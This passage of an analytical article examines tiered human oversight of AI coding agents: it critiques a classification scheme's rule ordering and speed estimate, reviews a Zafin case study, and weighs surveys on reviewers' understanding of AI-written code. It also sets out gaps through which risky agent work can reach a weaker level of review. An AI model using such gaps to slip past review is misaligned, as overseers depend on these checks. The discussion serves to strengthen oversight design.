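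3. If it affects them indirectly, and either involves personal data or cannot be reversed, it goes to level 2.
4. If the program's confidence in the classification is too low, the task goes to level 1.
5. If the code is one step from a regulated function in the chain of dependencies, it goes to level 1. If it is further away but still connected, it goes to level 2.
6. Everything else goes to level 3.

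The level determines what a person has to do. The examples and times are Kang's illustrations, not measurements.

| Level | Human role | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approves the approach before the agent writes code, then authorizes deployment | Lower the threshold for granting a loan | 4 hours |
| 2 | Authorizes deployment | Add a date filter to a banking app | 45 minutes |
| 3 | Responds if monitoring raises an alarm | Add retries to a CI pipeline | 8 minutes |

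Every level requires a record of the classification, the agent's work, the tests, the security scans and the monitoring. Levels 1 and 2 add the reviewer's identity and a signed authorization, and level 1 also requires the reasons for approval. An agent may never approve the deployment of its own code.

Suppose the company with the invoice page is a bank. Rule 1 does not apply because showing an invoice, unlike approving credit, is not a regulated function. The page affects customers directly, so rule 2 puts it at level 2. The agent writes and tests the page alone, and a person then decides whether to deploy it. The tests pass and the scans are clean because neither checks who owns an invoice, so that person may well approve the page. At level 1, somebody would have discussed the design before any code existed, which is a much better time to ask whose invoices a customer can download.

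The order of the rules also creates a fault. An internal tool one step from the credit approval code reaches rule 5 and goes to level 1. If the same tool faced customers, rule 2 would send it to level 2 first, so greater exposure would mean less oversight. This contradicts Kang's claim to have proved that raising a risk never reduces oversight. Uncertainty has the same problem, since rule 4 never applies to a task that rule 2 has already assigned to level 2. Moving the level 1 conditions in rules 4 and 5 ahead of rule 2 would fix both problems.

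An internal job that permanently deletes employees' records can end up at level 3, because personal data and irreversibility count only when code affects customers indirectly. Closing this gap also requires a new rule.

A company can move a type of task to a less strict level after at least 20 consecutive clean deployments, if there have been no anomalies, reviewers reject fewer than 5% of changes and the compliance team agrees. Twenty is a small number, since even if one deployment in 20 caused harm, the chance of a clean run that long would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The rejection threshold is worse, because reviewers who approve everything without reading it will always meet it. Kang recommends tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers change something, which would help to detect such reviewers.

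Kang estimates that the scheme preserves 91% of the speed of coding without oversight. The estimate assumes that 70% of tasks fall into level 3, 20% into level 2 and 10% into level 1, and that work proceeds at 98%, 85% and 55% of full speed:

0.7 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.911.

All six inputs are assumptions. The average is also slightly wrong if the shares count tasks, because slow tasks take up more of the total time. Adding up the times instead gives

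1 / (0.7/0.98 + 0.2/0.85 + 0.1/0.55) = 0.884,

or 88%. For a team that works mainly on credit approval, the figure would be much lower.

### A case study at a finance software company

Zafin, which makes pricing software for banks, has published figures from real work under a similar scheme. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) describes 49 feature requests that the company handled with its own platform, AIOS. Each agent has its own identity and limited permissions, and the platform logs what each agent does. People can review the work at intake, after planning and at the end, with more reviews for riskier tasks. If a request seems ambiguous, the agent can pause and ask about it.

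| | Pricing platform | Deal negotiation platform | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Average estimated effort saved | 38% | 76% | 53% |
| Average human interventions per request | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

The savings are based on developers' estimates of how long the work would have taken without AIOS, which their team leaders checked. All six authors work for Zafin, which built the platform. Daya and colleagues acknowledge that they had no controlled comparison, and suggest that the negotiation platform gained more because its code is simpler.

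The interventions are the more useful result for planning such a pipeline. Half of the requests needed two or more, so the agents were still some way from working alone. But an intervention could be a correction, a clarification or a nudge, and the study does not report how many faults the review gates caught or how many reached production. The study is therefore evidence that Zafin kept its controls running while it used agents, but not that the controls worked. Letting agents pause and ask would also have helped with the invoice page only if the agent that wrote it had noticed that ownership was in question.

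### What the approver understands

Human approval is a weak safeguard if the approver hasn't read the code carefully. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, conducted by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if readers believe that human reviewers are overloaded.

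Manual review is still the norm, and 82% of respondents said that developers review most or all AI-written code before it merges. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, though the other 74% may include many who were fairly confident. 58% said they grasp the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests, which CI already does.

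Such a reviewer could easily miss the fault in the invoice page, because the page's intent is clear and reasonable and the fault is a missing detail. Only 18% of respondents said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's effect on the wider system.

The survey also found that 47% of respondents work in organizations that rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Since 82% report manual review, at least 29% must have both kinds of review, if the same people answered both questions. In those cases the agent's review is an additional check, though it is likely to miss the same problems the agent missed when writing the code.

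Review capacity was the main bottleneck in software delivery for 45% of respondents, and 67% said pull requests had grown. A reviewer with five hours a week and 50 changes to read has six minutes for each. If only ten are risky and the other 40 can go without human review, each risky change gets half an hour. This is the best argument for graduated oversight, but it depends on choosing the right ten. In the survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

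CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, would send changes to payment logic, authorization rules, database structures and shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area. The rule is sensible and easy to automate, but it depends on which code a change touches. It would miss the invoice page, which is faulty because it involves no authorization rule. A team could cover this case by requiring the same review for any new route to customer data.

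None of these answers measures how many faults human approval catches. Engineering Leadership's *96% Engineers Don’t Fully Trust AI Output, Yet Only 48% Verify It* reports another survey with a much lower figure for checking than LeadDev's 82%. The gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on the question asked. Only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organizations track the defects that reach production, fewer than the 30% that track their use of AI tokens.

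A team can test how well its approvers catch faults by planting some, as Anthropic does with its review agents. Comparing the catch rate on quiet and busy days would also show how many changes a person can review before approval becomes a formality.
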